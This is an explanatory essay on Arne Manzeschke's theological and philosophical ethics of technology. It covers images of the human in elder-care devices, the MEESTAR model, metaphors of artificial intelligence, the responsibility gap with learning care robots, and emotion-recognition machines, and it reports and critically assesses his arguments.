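# Arne Manzeschke on intelligent machines and the image of the human

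## Who is Arne Manzeschke, and what does he ask about machines?

Arne Manzeschke is a German Protestant theologian and pastor who works on the ethics of technology, especially in medicine and elder care. He is professor of anthropology and ethics at the Lutheran University of Applied Sciences in Nuremberg (Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg), which an article from February 2026 still lists as his affiliation. Anthropology here means the philosophical and theological study of what a human being is, rather than the fieldwork discipline of the same name. He argues that anyone who builds a machine to deal with people has to assume something about what people are, and that people who live with such machines gradually come to see themselves differently. Most of this work is in German, scattered across talks, project reports and book chapters.

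Manzeschke came to machines fairly late. He was born in Hamburg in 1962, according to IxTheo's *Manzeschke, Arne 1962-*, an entry in a bibliographic index for theology. The earliest book in Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg's *Publikationen* (2020), a list of his writings, is a history of the Protestant bishop's office in Bavaria between the revolution of 1918 and the Nazi seizure of power, published in 2000. By 2007 he was writing about economic thinking in the church and co-editing a volume on whether economic aims govern what hospital doctors do. He also headed a small unit for theological ethics and anthropology at the University of Bayreuth. He called the unit a novelty and a gamble because the university had just cut back the theological chairs that trained teachers of religion. He justified it by arguing that the public largely accepts churches as legitimate voices in its debates, so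 academic theology has reason to follow those debates closely.

In 2010 he edited a collection called *Sei ökonomisch* ("Be economical"), whose subtitle includes the phrase *prägende Menschenbilder* ("formative images of the human"). He was therefore already using the term "image of the human", which is central to his later work on robots.

### Image of the human, image of technology

Theological anthropology is the study of what a human being is in relation to God, to other people and to the rest of creation. Wustmans (2025), in *Mensch (ethisch)*, places it at the intersection of ethics and dogmatics, the account of what Christians believe. It became a named discipline only in the twentieth century, though the Bible is full of implicit ideas about what humans are. Recent work in the field deals with dignity and human rights and, increasingly, with the body and with people as vulnerable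 and incomplete. Care for the old is therefore a natural subject for someone trained in it.

An image of the human (*Menschenbild*) is a set of assumptions, often unspoken, about what human beings are, need and can do. An image of technology (*Technikbild*) is a similar set of assumptions about machines. According to Manzeschke, Assadi and colleagues (2026) in *ADMIRE*, people interpret situations through these images and act accordingly, mostly without noticing. Engineers do this when they design a device, and users do it when they encounter the device. If engineers and users assume different things, the product may fail even though every part of it works.

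A designer may, for example, picture old people as a set of failing functions and build a device that watches and corrects them. Another may picture them as fit, disciplined pensioners and build a device that trains them. In a set of guidelines from 2013, Manzeschke and three co-authors warned against both pictures because each is one-sided. There is deeper uncertainty about the technology, because people do not agree on what it is. Manzeschke and colleagues ask whether an intelligent system is just a programmable apparatus with a few more features than a ticket machine, or whether it should have some kind of legal personhood, as the European Parliament once suggested.

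### Assistive technology for old people

The guidelines come from the study that made his name in this field. Manzeschke was then at the Institute for Technology, Theology and Natural Sciences at LMU Munich, where he led an office for ethics and anthropology in health care. The German research ministry was funding assistive technology to let old people stay at home longer, along with research on its ethics. The technology included sensors and cameras that register what someone does in the flat, automatic control of heating and irons, monitors for vital signs, and eventually care robots. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) reported their findings in *Ergebnisse der Studie »Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme«*. Over ten months in 2012, they had examined the funded projects, interviewed experts and run focus groups. The empirical part was small, as Manzeschke later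 said.

They insisted throughout that nobody can judge such a device in isolation, because it is one piece of a "socio-technical arrangement" that also includes the old person, the daughter two hundred kilometres away, the nursing service and the insurer. A home also holds a person's memories and relationships, so it is more than a building to fit with equipment. They cited a parallel study of user barriers, which had found that the products hardly fitted older people's needs and that their development was driven mainly by what was technically possible. This is the practical root of his question, since developers had built the devices around an idea of old people that was often wrong.

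The study's best-known product is MEESTAR, a model for the ethical assessment of assistive technology. A group, ideally drawn from several disciplines, examines one concrete arrangement under seven headings (care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-understanding), considering each from the standpoint of the individual, the organisation and society. It then assigns one of four grades, from unobjectionable to unacceptable. No grade is positive, because the model is meant to identify where a project is likely to hurt someone, which it does well. But participants judge only the case in front of them, without comparing it to a hypothetical alternative, so the model does not prompt them to ask whether a person should do the job instead. The heading "self-understanding" does bring in dominant images of ageing, but the group starts from a system that somebody has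 already conceived and can easily overlook the beliefs about people that led to it.

A detail of German care policy shows how much such a belief can matter. In a text first published in 2014 and included in *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels* (Manzeschke, 2015), Manzeschke examined the assessment scheme proposed for a reform of care insurance. The scheme defined independence as the ability to do something without help from *other persons*, so someone who manages with a technical aid counts as independent. If a device replaces the helper, the old person becomes more independent on paper, the care grade stays low, and the insurer saves money. Manzeschke thought this effect was probably unintended, and the outcome conceivable but hardly desirable. He does not use the word *Menschenbild* at that point, but the definition plainly contains one, in which a person is doing well when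 they need no other person.

Manzeschke kept finding cases in the workshops he ran. Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg's *Vorträge und Veranstaltungen* (2021), a list of his talks and events, includes sessions from 2016 to 2018 with teams working on a robotic household help, emotion-sensitive training systems for autistic people, technology to prevent bedsores in hospices, and assistance for people with dementia. These machines are modest by the standards of 2026, but they affect people who often cannot object, so the harm from a wrong assumption can go unnoticed.

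### Public roles and later work

By 2017 Manzeschke held the Nuremberg professorship, which was then for the health professions, and public bodies had begun to invite him. On 21 June 2017 he spoke in Berlin at the annual conference of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which advises the federal government and parliament on ethical questions. The conference was about autonomous systems and how intelligent machines change us, and more than 500 people attended, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Wie wird die Zukunft mit intelligenten Maschinen?* (2017). The slides for his talk, *Medizinmaschinen und Pflegeroboter* (Manzeschke, 2017), cover machines ranging from hospital transport robots to insulin pumps and brain stimulators that regulate themselves. He predicted that the machines would soon outperform people, who would depend on them both in daily life and for what they can know,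 because nobody could check an algorithm's recommendations in reasonable time. He argued that if people want to stay in control, they will have to limit what the machines can do, which raises the question of what criteria to use.

He left that question open in his slides, but it shows the direction of his thinking. Any criterion for holding back a capable machine has to rest on some view of what people should keep doing themselves, and that view will not come from engineering.

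On 13 May 2019, Manzeschke gave a statement to the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, entitled (in translation) "Intelligent care. Ethical and anthropological perspectives on the use of AI in care". On 26 June he spoke again at the Ethics Council, at its conference on robots in nursing. The programme lists him in a forum on robotics, new images of old age and anthropological perspectives, where he spoke on assistance, relationship and cooperation (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2019). His essay "Homo imagines faber", on human beings as makers of images, came out in 2017, the year of his first Ethics Council talk.

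The other main setting for Manzeschke's work is Integrated Research (*Integrierte Forschung*), a federal funding programme that brings ethical, social and legal work into technical projects from the start. The 2012 study had been companion research (*Begleitforschung*), in which ethicists accompanied technology projects funded by the ministry. Under the newer programme, they are supposed to take part while a project can still change direction. Manzeschke already had a reason to want this. In 2013 he and his co-authors had cited the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that nobody can foresee what a technology will do early on, and by the time its effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change. In 2020 Manzeschke and the philosopher Bruno Gransche edited a volume on the programme, *Das geteilte Ganze*, which can mean either "the divided whole" or "the shared whole".

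Manzeschke does not think early involvement is enough, though. The established methods for bringing ethics into engineering mostly collect explicit knowledge, such as legal rules or survey answers. He and his colleagues object that these methods underrate what developers take for granted and never write down. Within the programme, they built a workshop tool called ADMIRE to try to bring out these unstated assumptions.

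Manzeschke has continued to write on the subject in other recent texts. In *Genauer hinsehen*, a short essay on the pandemic, Manzeschke (2022) acknowledged that digital networks had held much of society together but denied that they were a cure-all. He wrote a chapter with the roboticist Jochen Steil on the experience of robots (2024) and another with Gransche on natural and artificial intelligence (2025). In 2026 he and Thomas Wittenberg published an edited volume on the ethics of AI in biomedical engineering.

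### Serious moral questions

Throughout this work, Manzeschke returns to a sentence from the German philosopher Gernot Böhme, who set out in *Ethik im Kontext* (1997) to say which moral questions are serious. For Böhme, a moral question is serious if the answer to it settles "who and what we are as human beings" and what sort of society we share. Manzeschke opened the 2013 study with this sentence, used it again in the article on assistive technology, and translated it into English with his colleagues in 2026.

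Böhme's definition of a serious moral question does not depend on the size of the possible harm. A badly wired stairlift can kill someone, but whether to repair it is not a serious moral question in his sense, because the answer doesn't affect who we are. Whether a town looks after its frail residents with visits or with sensors does affect who we are. In 2013 Manzeschke and colleagues asked, roughly, how to do justice to old people in their need while helping them lead a life of their own, and what technical help does to the ties that hold a society together. His guiding question could be stated more generally as who we become if we hand a given task to a given machine.

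If that is the question, it has to be addressed before rules for machines. The opening guideline of the 2013 study, for example, is that assistive technology should help its users lead a self-determined life. A woman with dementia might be able to stay in her flat only if sensors record what she does there. She would have less privacy, and so less self-determination, than before, but perhaps more self-determination than in a nursing home. The study describes this trade-off and leaves it open. The guideline cannot settle it either, because which comparison counts depends on a question about human beings: what self-determination is and why it matters to a person whose powers are failing. In 2026 the authors accordingly withhold ethical judgement while describing the images of the human involved, and treat those images as the basis for such judgement.

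An obvious objection to putting anthropology first is that people who disagree completely about what a human being is can still agree on data protection and an off switch, and a country that waited to settle the anthropology would have neither. Manzeschke has not waited, since the 2013 guidelines recommend both, along with clear liability. The priority he gives to anthropology therefore concerns what justifies a rule, and he can still write rules in the meantime. Böhme's definition is also so broad that almost any device in a frail person's bedroom would count as serious, and it gives no help in ranking them.

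Manzeschke also starts with the human being because the people who write the rules for machines live with them too. He and his colleagues hold that technology shapes how people perceive themselves and the world, and how they judge. In ten years, a rule may seem obvious only because everyone has got used to what it permits. Manzeschke concedes that people may be wary of care technology today only because they are not used to it, but he replies that some habits are bad and that a society has to ask which ones it wants before it acquires them.

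## How do people come to understand themselves through machines?

Manzeschke explains how machines change people's view of themselves mostly in terms of images and words. In his account, people model machines on a picture they have of themselves, and later describe themselves in terms that come from the machines. He develops this idea in three chapters written with Bruno Gransche, two of which appear in Heinlein and Huchler (2024), *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft*, a collection on AI and society. One of these two treats AI as a "techno-myth". The other is titled "Bilder machen Menschen", which in German can mean "people make images" or "images make people". Manzeschke's argument needs both readings, and the first could be true without the second.

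### Machines modelled on people

In the slides for his talk on nursing robots at the German Ethics Council, Manzeschke (2019) noted that humans and animals are the model for a robot's body. Ideas about a relationship with a robot likewise follow relationships between people, or between people and animals. He mentions the robot dog Aibo and the robot seal Paro, whose designers plainly had a view of what people respond to.

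Most machines, such as a self-regulating insulin pump, do not resemble humans. AI is a mixed case, because much of the resemblance lies in the name. In 1955, researchers applying for money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College defined their problem as getting a machine to behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Manzeschke and Gransche, following the historian Rudolf Seising, point out that this definition concerns only outward behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside. They also give two practical reasons for the name. The applicants wanted funding, and they wanted to set themselves apart from cybernetics, the field of Norbert Wiener, who was famous at the time.

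That somewhat weakens the first step. If the founders chose the word partly for tactical reasons, they may not have had a worked-out image of the human. But the word still evoked an image, because everyone who heard it already had some idea of what an intelligent person is like.

Manzeschke and Gransche write that a web search for images of AI turns up mostly humanoid robots, sexless and unclothed, white or silver against a cool blue. Some reach out a hand as in Michelangelo's fresco of the creation of Adam. They connect the blue with the Virgin Mary's cloak and the white with the colours of God and the saints, which seems a stretch, since many technology companies use blue. They are more convincing when they point out that the robots have no power cable or charging station, so a device that depends entirely on electricity looks as if it moved by itself, like an animal.

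### Borrowed words

New technology arrives before people have words for it, so they borrow some. Gransche and Manzeschke take from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who wrote a well-known book on metaphor, the view that ordinary thinking is largely metaphorical, and not just ordinary speech. In their techno-myth chapter in Heinlein and Huchler they write out what a metaphor contains as a formula:

B is A in respect H, without x and with y.

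For AI, the full comparison is roughly that such computer systems (B) are like naturally intelligent beings (A) in solving problems (H), but without emotions (x) and with a perfect memory (y). The phrase "artificial intelligence" leaves out H, x and y, so a listener learns that the machine resembles a person but has to guess in what respect. This is probably the most useful idea in the chapter, because anyone can apply it to "the algorithm decided" or "the autonomous car" and see what is missing.

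Borrowing the word "intelligence" to compare humans and machines can do harm because people don't understand it well in either. In its 2019 definition, the European Union's expert group on AI described AI as systems with "intelligent" behaviour, putting the word in quotation marks. The group admitted that the concept is vague for both machines and humans, and said that researchers usually work with rationality instead. Gransche and Manzeschke ask why, in that case, nobody speaks of artificial rationality. They argue that the term "intelligence" is so empty that people accept almost any further comparison and can picture AI as a child, a servant, a golem or a god.

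They also argue that "intelligence" was never a literal word for people either. It comes from the Latin for picking out from between, as when someone sorts lentils from little stones. People began using it for the mind so long ago that they have forgotten it was a metaphor. Similarly, "autonomy" first described states free of foreign rule, and Kant did much to extend it to individuals. So calling a person intelligent is as figurative as calling a machine intelligent, but people are more used to it.

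This argument is weak because the origin of a word does not fix what it means now, and people who call a child intelligent do not have that origin in mind. A worse problem is that it undercuts another of their claims. In the summary of the same chapter, they state without qualification that AI does not decide, learn, act or think. If "intelligent" is figurative for humans and machines alike, and only habit separates the two uses, they cannot defend that denial by appealing to what the word properly means. They also adopt a "usage-dependent realism", on which nobody can single out one of several competing terms as the right one as long as all of them help people coordinate what they do. To say that machines do not think, they need some difference between people and machines that does not come from language.

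Manzeschke and Gransche look for a feature that human and machine intelligence share in "Synergie der Intelligenzen?", the third chapter of Richter, Drewitz and colleagues (2025), *Zusammenwirken von natürlicher und künstlicher Intelligenz*. The book grew out of a symposium in Braunschweig in February 2023 on how humans and machines might act together, whose organisers hoped for a synergy between natural and artificial intelligence. Manzeschke and Gransche reply that two things can only be compared in a respect in which they are alike, and that the organisers assumed this was intelligence before anyone had shown that the word means the same thing for humans and machines. Speed cannot be the shared feature, because a pocket calculator does sums faster than any person and nobody calls it intelligent.

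Part of the chapter again relies on etymology. The German *zusammen* ("together") is related to the English "same", and the authors infer that anyone who speaks of humans and machines working together already assumes they are at least minimally the same. They count fitting together as enough sameness, but things can fit together without being alike, as a key and a lock do.

Their comparison with dogs is much better. The chapter explains that people and dogs have been able to hunt together for thousands of years because they have similar needs. Both have bodies, prefer food to hunger and company to being alone, and suffer when their needs aren't met. Some dogs will try to pull a drowning person out of the water without any training, because they have some grasp of what it is to fight for one's life. According to the authors, an AI system does not prefer being switched on to being switched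 off. They think humans have more in common even with an octopus than with an AI system, and that a machine that uses language fluently resembles us only in its output.

They assert this about machines without examining any particular system, and whether a machine could have feelings or moral standing is a separate dispute. The comparison is relevant to the loop because it implies that a human being is first of all a living body that wants things, and only then a solver of problems. This is also an image of the human, and Manzeschke measures the others against it. Anyone who thinks that reasoning is what matters most about people will find the comparison with the dog unconvincing.

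### The way back

People have described themselves as machines. In the eighteenth century, the physician La Mettrie wrote *L'homme machine* ("Man a Machine"). People compared the heart to a pump, and in the nineteenth century Ernst Kapp, an early philosopher of technology, compared the nerves to a telegraph network. Later, people called the brain a computer and the computer an artificial brain. Seising, whom Gransche and Manzeschke quote, says neither of these last two comparisons has a scientific basis.

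A newer example is the phrase "human in the loop", which means keeping a person involved in an automated process to protect human control. In the 2025 chapter, Manzeschke and Gransche object that the phrase describes a creature with a body, feelings and intentions as if it were a component, such as a switch or a filter.

None of this explains how the change happens or shows that it affects more than how people talk. One explanation is that the meanings of words gradually change. Gransche and Manzeschke write that human intelligence is currently the ordinary case, so speakers have to add "artificial" when they mean a machine's. If machine intelligence became the ordinary case, people would have to add "emotional" or "social" when they meant their own. Machines would then literally be intelligent without having matched human abilities, because the word's meaning would have changed to cover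 what they could already do.

The word "robot" shows most clearly what could be lost when people understand themselves through machines. It comes from the Czech for forced labour, and the original comparison was that machines would serve people as serfs served their lord. Today more people know about robots than about serfs, so a teacher might explain a serf as a kind of robot. But a serf had wishes of his own, and serfdom was wrong because the lord overrode them. On the authors' account, a robot has no wishes to override, so people who understood the serf through the robot would miss the coercion.

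That case is made up, and there is little evidence of real ones. Gransche and Manzeschke report that Chinese participants at a 2021 workshop in Karlsruhe told them that the Chinese word for intelligence now occurs only in the term for AI, while speakers use other words for people. Even if this is accurate, it suggests the opposite, because speakers who keep separate words for people have given up a word to machines without changing how they describe themselves.

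Manzeschke relies mainly on Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher who studied how metaphors guide thought, for the idea that a metaphor can change how people understand the thing that supplied it. According to Blumenberg, everyday life must always have included such transfers back. Manzeschke and Gransche add that these transfers may enrich the older concept, so they do not object to them as such. Comparing human memory with a computer's might teach somebody that human memory works quite differently, but the comparison becomes a problem when people forget that they are making one.

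In a 1961 lecture, Blumenberg also distinguished a "world model" from a "world picture". A world model is the scientific account of how nature works. People use a world picture to understand where they stand in the world and what matters in it. He thought that modern science no longer supplies a world picture but that people keep using its models as if they were one, as some did when they turned Darwin's theory into a doctrine about how to live. Manzeschke and Gransche suspect the same is happening with AI. The distinction is a good test for the second half of the loop. A scientist may treat the brain as a computer to predict something about it. Someone who concludes that they are a rather slow computer, and therefore worth less than a fast one, has turned the model into a world picture, and the model doesn't justify that conclusion.

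In slides from 2016, Manzeschke cited a thesis of the Italian philosopher Massimo de Carolis that might explain why people make the move anyway. It holds that to know a thing now means being able to reproduce it technically. If people really thought so, they would count whatever a machine could reproduce of human speech or care as understood, and would no longer count the rest as knowledge. The thesis is too strong as a claim about what knowledge is, because astronomers know a great deal about stars, which they cannot build. Reproducing behaviour also isn't the same as understanding it, since a machine could satisfy the Dartmouth definition while working quite differently from a person. The thesis is plausible as a description of an attitude, especially among people who build things, but somebody would have to find out how common that attitude is.

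Gransche and Manzeschke themselves raise the most awkward objection. Towards the end of their techno-myth chapter in Heinlein and Huchler, they remark that AI draws on older ideas and so far contributes hardly anything to them. People's ideas of a child, a slave or a genius shape how they think of AI, but AI barely affects those ideas. This is close to saying that the second half of the loop has not happened. Earlier in the same chapter, though, they say that AI does alter how people see themselves in relation to the superhuman. Perhaps both are true, and AI influences some concepts more than others, "intelligence" most of all. Most of their online sources date from 2022 or before, so their judgment may also be out of date. Either way, settling the question would take evidence of how people actually talk and think, and they offer no survey or study of usage.

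The 2025 chapter gives a second explanation, which does not depend on words. Human and machine intelligence do not naturally fit together, so somebody has to make them fit, and people have to do some of the adjusting. Human intelligence includes far more than the parts a machine can connect to. Abilities grow with practice and weaken when people permanently hand them over. For instance, a nurse who has to record her work in a form that software can read will get plenty of practice at noticing what the form covers and less at noticing anything else, so after some years she might come to resemble the form's description of her.

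This version of the loop is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to take a metaphor literally, and researchers could test it by checking which skills people lose. The loop also works through measurement. Manzeschke and Gransche argue that a measure always reflects somebody's interests and values. People put their own judgements into an AI system when they choose and label its data, but the results look like objective findings, and other people then adopt them as the standard. So a machine that people first measured against themselves changes the standard they use. Manzeschke and Gransche conclude that it might be wiser to keep human and machine intelligence apart and let each do what it is good at, although they admit they don't know how people would then benefit from the machine.

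### How much of this is theology?

The loop has a religious background. In the Bible, God makes human beings in his image and later, in the Ten Commandments, forbids them to make images. The subtitle of Manzeschke's 2017 essay "Homo imagines faber" places image-making between idolatry and self-reflection. In "Bilder machen Menschen", he and Gransche treat the ban as one side of an old ambivalence, because the tradition that rejected images as seductive also made them to represent a holy order.

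The authors themselves conclude that people cannot live without images and should therefore put them into words and argue about them. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* filled its front page with a photograph of the burning towers and no text. They accept that such a picture may stand in for what nobody can say, but argue that a society still needs sentences if it wants to agree on what an event means.

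One can accept all of that without believing in God, but a theologian could draw a stronger conclusion from the ban on images. If God made human beings in his image, and nobody may make a picture of God, then no picture of a human being can be final, even a flattering one. That would be a reason to distrust every image of the human, including Manzeschke's own, whereas the argument from metaphor is only a reason to use such images carefully.

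The two authors draw more on theology when they discuss people who see themselves as creators, as some AI researchers have. Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, the clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's children, who would one day replace it. According to one story, Joel Moses and Gerald Sussman, two computer scientists at MIT, were each told by their grandfathers at their bar mitzvahs that they descended from that rabbi, and were given the spell to wake the golem. They wrote the spell down separately, and the versions matched. Their teacher Marvin Minsky said his own grandfather had told him the same thing, but he hadn't believed it.

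Here the machine has plainly changed the self-image of its builder, not its user. The authors trace this to the reasoning that because God made intelligent creatures, whoever makes intelligent creatures is like God, and whoever makes better ones is a better God. They give a neat theological reply, though only in the footnotes. Biblical Hebrew has a verb for creating, *bara*, whose subject is always God, and it uses other words for what humans make. Creation in the Bible also includes keeping the world in existence, so producing something new is not enough to count as creating in that sense. A person who builds a clever machine has therefore made something, as people do, and has not become more like God.

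The main text can sound godless. Alluding to Goethe's poem "Prometheus", the authors call it an enlightened insight that no ear above the clouds hears human complaints, and they warn against imagining such an ear in the computing cloud. A footnote adds that believers hold that there is such an ear, and think themselves enlightened precisely because they do not place their hope in one that humans have built. Believers and unbelievers both refuse to worship the machine, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on which of them is right. Gransche, the philosopher of the two, is the first author of this chapter, which may explain why the believers' view is in a footnote.

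The other texts contain even less theology. "Synergie der Intelligenzen?" cites a theological dictionary of the New Testament, but only for the meaning of the Greek preposition *syn*. The 2026 paper on ADMIRE makes no theological argument. Manzeschke seems to have got his question from theological anthropology, but his premises in these works come mostly from philosophy. This is a practical advantage, because a team of engineers will not adopt a method that requires them to share a creed. It also means he has to give reasons that an unbeliever can check when he says that a human being is more than what a machine can connect to.

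A 2023 survey by the theologian Frederike van Oorschot suggests another objection, that German theologians draw their pictures of AI more from their anthropology than from current technology. This objection seems to fit Manzeschke poorly. He worked as a programmer before he studied theology, according to the note on contributors in Richter and colleagues, and his work on care assistance kept him close to real devices and their developers.

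The chapters with Gransche are more open to the charge. The one on the techno-myth has more pages on Prometheus and his relatives than on how any AI system works. This is fair enough in a study of myths, since a new generation of machines would not change what Wiener wrote about the golem. The lack of technical detail matters more for the claim that machines have no preferences, on which the comparison with dogs depends, because the authors base this claim about machines on their view of what a living being is.

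## Can a machine act, care or bear responsibility?

People already work and talk with intelligent machines, yet, as Manzeschke and colleagues write in the ADMIRE paper, "we still do not fully understand who or what we are dealing with". Their main example is from February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal personhood as "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. They remark that this was before there were any large language models. They also mention Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot Sophia, a citizen of Saudi Arabia since 2017.

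Electronic personhood could work like the legal personhood of a limited company, which can own property and lose a lawsuit although nobody thinks it has feelings. A robot could have its own insurance fund, and an injured patient would claim against that fund. But people would have to pay into it, and a manufacturer might use the robot's legal status to avoid liability. In 2020 the European Parliament itself took the view that AI systems have no legal personality. In any case, the status would settle only who pays, not what the machine is or whether anyone did wrong.

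### Four relations, and a patient who falls

Manzeschke and his co-authors use a scheme called AMTIR, which Bruno Gransche and four colleagues published in 2014, to describe how people deal with machines. It classifies relations by the control people hand over, so different people can have different relations to the same machine.

- **Use** is the handling of a tool. The person keeps all the control.
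- **Operation** is the running of a machine. The person hands over operational control, meaning the steering of the task while it is under way.
- **Interaction** involves handing over strategic control as well, meaning the choice of how to do the task. Person and machine negotiate which aims come first.
- **Coaction** is "acting in technical systems". The ADMIRE paper does not specify the control delegated here. A plausible reading is that there is no single moment of handing over, because people act under conditions that the system already sets.

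Suppose a nurse uses a sliding board to move Mrs Albrecht, who cannot stand alone, from her bed to a chair. The board is a tool. If Mrs Albrecht falls, the nurse is responsible, unless the board broke or the care home had left the nurse to do a two-person job alone.

A nurse using an electric hoist fastens the sling and decides when to lift, while the motor controls the speed. If the patient fell, an inspector would check the sling, the maintenance records and the motor. The nurse, the care home and the manufacturer may all bear some responsibility, but the inspector can usually tell what each contributed.

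Interaction would need a robot. Machines that lift people are not new. In a talk at the Ethics Council's conference on care robots, Stephan Brandenburg listed RI-Man, a robot that can lift and carry people with limited mobility (slides published by Deutscher Ethikrat, 2019). In a hypothetical case with a version that learns, the nurse wants Mrs Albrecht at the table by noon, the robot detects that she is tense and proposes waiting, and they settle on a slow transfer. If she falls, the nurse did not choose the grip, and neither did the manufacturer, because the software had been adapting to Mrs Albrecht for weeks.

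In coaction, the whole home runs on a system that combines bed sensors, staff rotas and mealtimes. It schedules the transfer, sends the robot and instructs the nurse to stand on the left. Nobody on the ward decided that Mrs Albrecht should get up at 11.40. The nurse followed an instruction, the manager approved the system as a whole, and the supplier maintains it for forty homes. Each did something small and reasonable. The manager probably bears the most responsibility, because they organised the ward so that nobody looks at Mrs Albrecht before the robot lifts her.

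A person can hand over control and still keep some responsibility, though. A senior nurse who leaves the transfer to a trainee gives up control but still answers for having chosen him. The trainee takes on a share of the responsibility because others can hold him to account. If a robot cannot take on such a share, either people keep all of the responsibility or part of it falls to no one.

### The responsibility gap

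The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manzeschke described his own version in his 2019 talk, transcribed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019). An engineer gives the robot a general program, someone adapts it to the user at home, and then the robot keeps learning. Neither the engineer nor the user knows exactly what it learns. Manzeschke called this a "freedom gap" (*Freiheitslücke*) that is also a responsibility gap, and said that society has to discuss and shape it.

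In *Assistenz, Beziehung, Cooperation*, the slides for the talk, Manzeschke (2019) calls the meeting of human and robot "staged", since robots would not exist without human intentions. People, not the robot, therefore bear responsibility for what happens in it. In the discussion afterwards, he denied that robots have intentions in the strict sense, by which he meant a mind consciously directing itself towards something. He said that sensor data trigger sequences of movements, which can vary, but that questions about intentions should be asked about the robot's designers. A developer in the audience objected that developers think hard about their users. Manzeschke replied that he had meant only the robots, and added that what people build into a robot is not the same as what it then does.

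That last remark makes his position harder to defend. If the two can differ, looking for the people behind the robot may not reveal anyone who intended the harmful movement. Liability law can cover such cases. In Germany, the keeper of a pet dog is liable for a bite that the keeper could not have foreseen, and a similar rule could apply to robots. But liability settles compensation, and Mrs Albrecht's daughter may also want somebody to admit a mistake when, as in many accidents without robots, nobody made one. The moral problem is most serious where somebody could have made the robot's behaviour foreseeable, for instance by stopping it from learning after installation or by testing it again after every change. Manzeschke did not discuss such measures in the talk.

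Manzeschke's denial that machines act also rests on his definition of acting. In their chapter in Richter and colleagues, he and Gransche adopt the philosopher Josef Derbolav's definition of an action as something a being wants, reflects on, plans and pursues as a goal. On this view, humans act, animals behave, and inorganic nature has only processes. Autonomy in the demanding sense would require a system to accept or reject laws as its own on the basis of its preferences. But Manzeschke and Gransche hesitate to group AI with stones and toasters. They concede that it affects what people do in a different way, and leave open whether it needs a category of its own.

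Manzeschke's own titles show how hard it is to keep to this vocabulary. A 2019 paper on operating theatres, which he wrote with Jochen Steil and others, has "hybrid action of humans and machines" in its title, according to the list from Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg. The subtitle that Manzeschke and Reichel (2019) chose in *Roboter in der Pflege* is about humans, machines and "other helpful beings".

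### Care without a carer

In the 2019 talk Manzeschke divided what robots do for old people into assistance, relationship and cooperation. Assistance includes handing someone a glass, supporting them as they walk and monitoring them. People are sometimes grateful that a robot does this instead of a person, especially when they would otherwise feel ashamed. He also sees no objection in principle to using robots to spare nurses' backs. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), in its opinion on robotics in care, likewise noted that robots can support carers in physically demanding tasks.

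In ordinary social relationships, Manzeschke said, people treat one another as ends in themselves. A robot cannot do this because it has no inner life. This can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on the situation. A woman may prefer a machine to wash her because nobody is there to see her, but want somebody with her when she is frightened at night.

He bases the distinction on Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher who set out in 1928 how living things differ from other bodies. A living body produces and maintains its own boundary from within, while a stone ends wherever someone happened to cut it. A living being's purpose also lies in its own existence, whereas people have to give chairs and robots their purpose. Plessner further distinguished the outer world of bodies in space from the shared world (*Mitwelt*) in which people live as social beings. Manzeschke declined to choose which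 of these two worlds a robot belongs to. It is a lifeless body, like the chair, but it also seems to enter into a relationship with people.

The argument from purpose is weaker than it looks. Parents may have a child because the farm needs an heir, but the child is still an end in itself. Since the purpose a being was created for doesn't settle what it is, the argument has to rest on the claim that robots have no inner life. Manzeschke asserted this without showing it, though it was a safe assertion about the care robots of 2019.

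A human carer does not guarantee care, since an exhausted nurse may treat a patient as the next item on a list. But a colleague can appeal to the nurse, who may be ashamed and do better tomorrow, and those robots had nothing comparable. At the same conference, the ethicist Mark Schweda recalled a study of people with an assistance system at home. When asked what they liked about it, they particularly praised the visits from the person who maintained it, because they could have a chat.

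Manzeschke worries that care robots might be too obliging. Designers build them to adapt to the user and make everything easy, but he thinks people mature by dealing with resistance, even in old age. He denies that removing every difficulty does people a favour, though he does not want to add artificial hardships to anyone's last years. A good carer sometimes says, "You can reach that yourself." Engineers could program a robot to do the same, so his criticism is partly about design. It is less clear whether the user would take the remark as encouragement or as a fault in the robot.

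### Machines that read and show feelings

Manzeschke has worked on emotions since at least 2016. In the ADMIRE paper, he and his colleagues call for a more nuanced approach than the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system breaks a facial expression down into the movements of individual muscles. Software can then infer a feeling from these movements, but that inference is doubtful. The paper cites a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, who found that people often scowl without being angry and are often angry without scowling. This finding counts against the inference but not against the coding system, which only records facial movements.

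Manzeschke took the subject further in "Emotion Recognition in Healthcare" (2026), a chapter he wrote with Galia Assadi and two others. According to the ADMIRE paper's summary, they combined sensor measurements with the New Phenomenology, Hermann Schmitz's philosophy of how people feel things in their own bodies. They argued that human emotions and their technical representations need thorough investigation because these are central to how people understand themselves.

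A camera that scores pain from facial expressions might get painkillers sooner to a man with advanced dementia who cannot say that he is in pain. No number of extra sensors will capture what the pain is like for him, but that alone is no reason to reject the camera, since a thermometer doesn't capture what a fever is like either. The camera becomes dangerous if nurses take its score for the pain itself and stop looking at the man, because he may then get no painkillers when he suffers with a still face.

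In the 2019 talk, Manzeschke said that robots simulate social and emotional exchange, which tempts people to say "he thinks" or "she feels". Someone who knows that a robot seal is a machine can enjoy it much as people enjoy a puppet. A person with dementia may not know this, in which case their comfort depends on a false belief that someone else has set up.

### Appearances, moral machines and subjects

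The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh would start from the comfort. In 2009 he proposed that robot ethics should turn to an "ethics of appearance" and to the human good as it emerges in experience and practice. There is a good case for this, because nobody can inspect another being's inner life directly, and a robot's effect on a lonely person depends largely on how it appears to them. Ethicists who wait for a theory of machine minds will also have no guidance to offer nursing homes.

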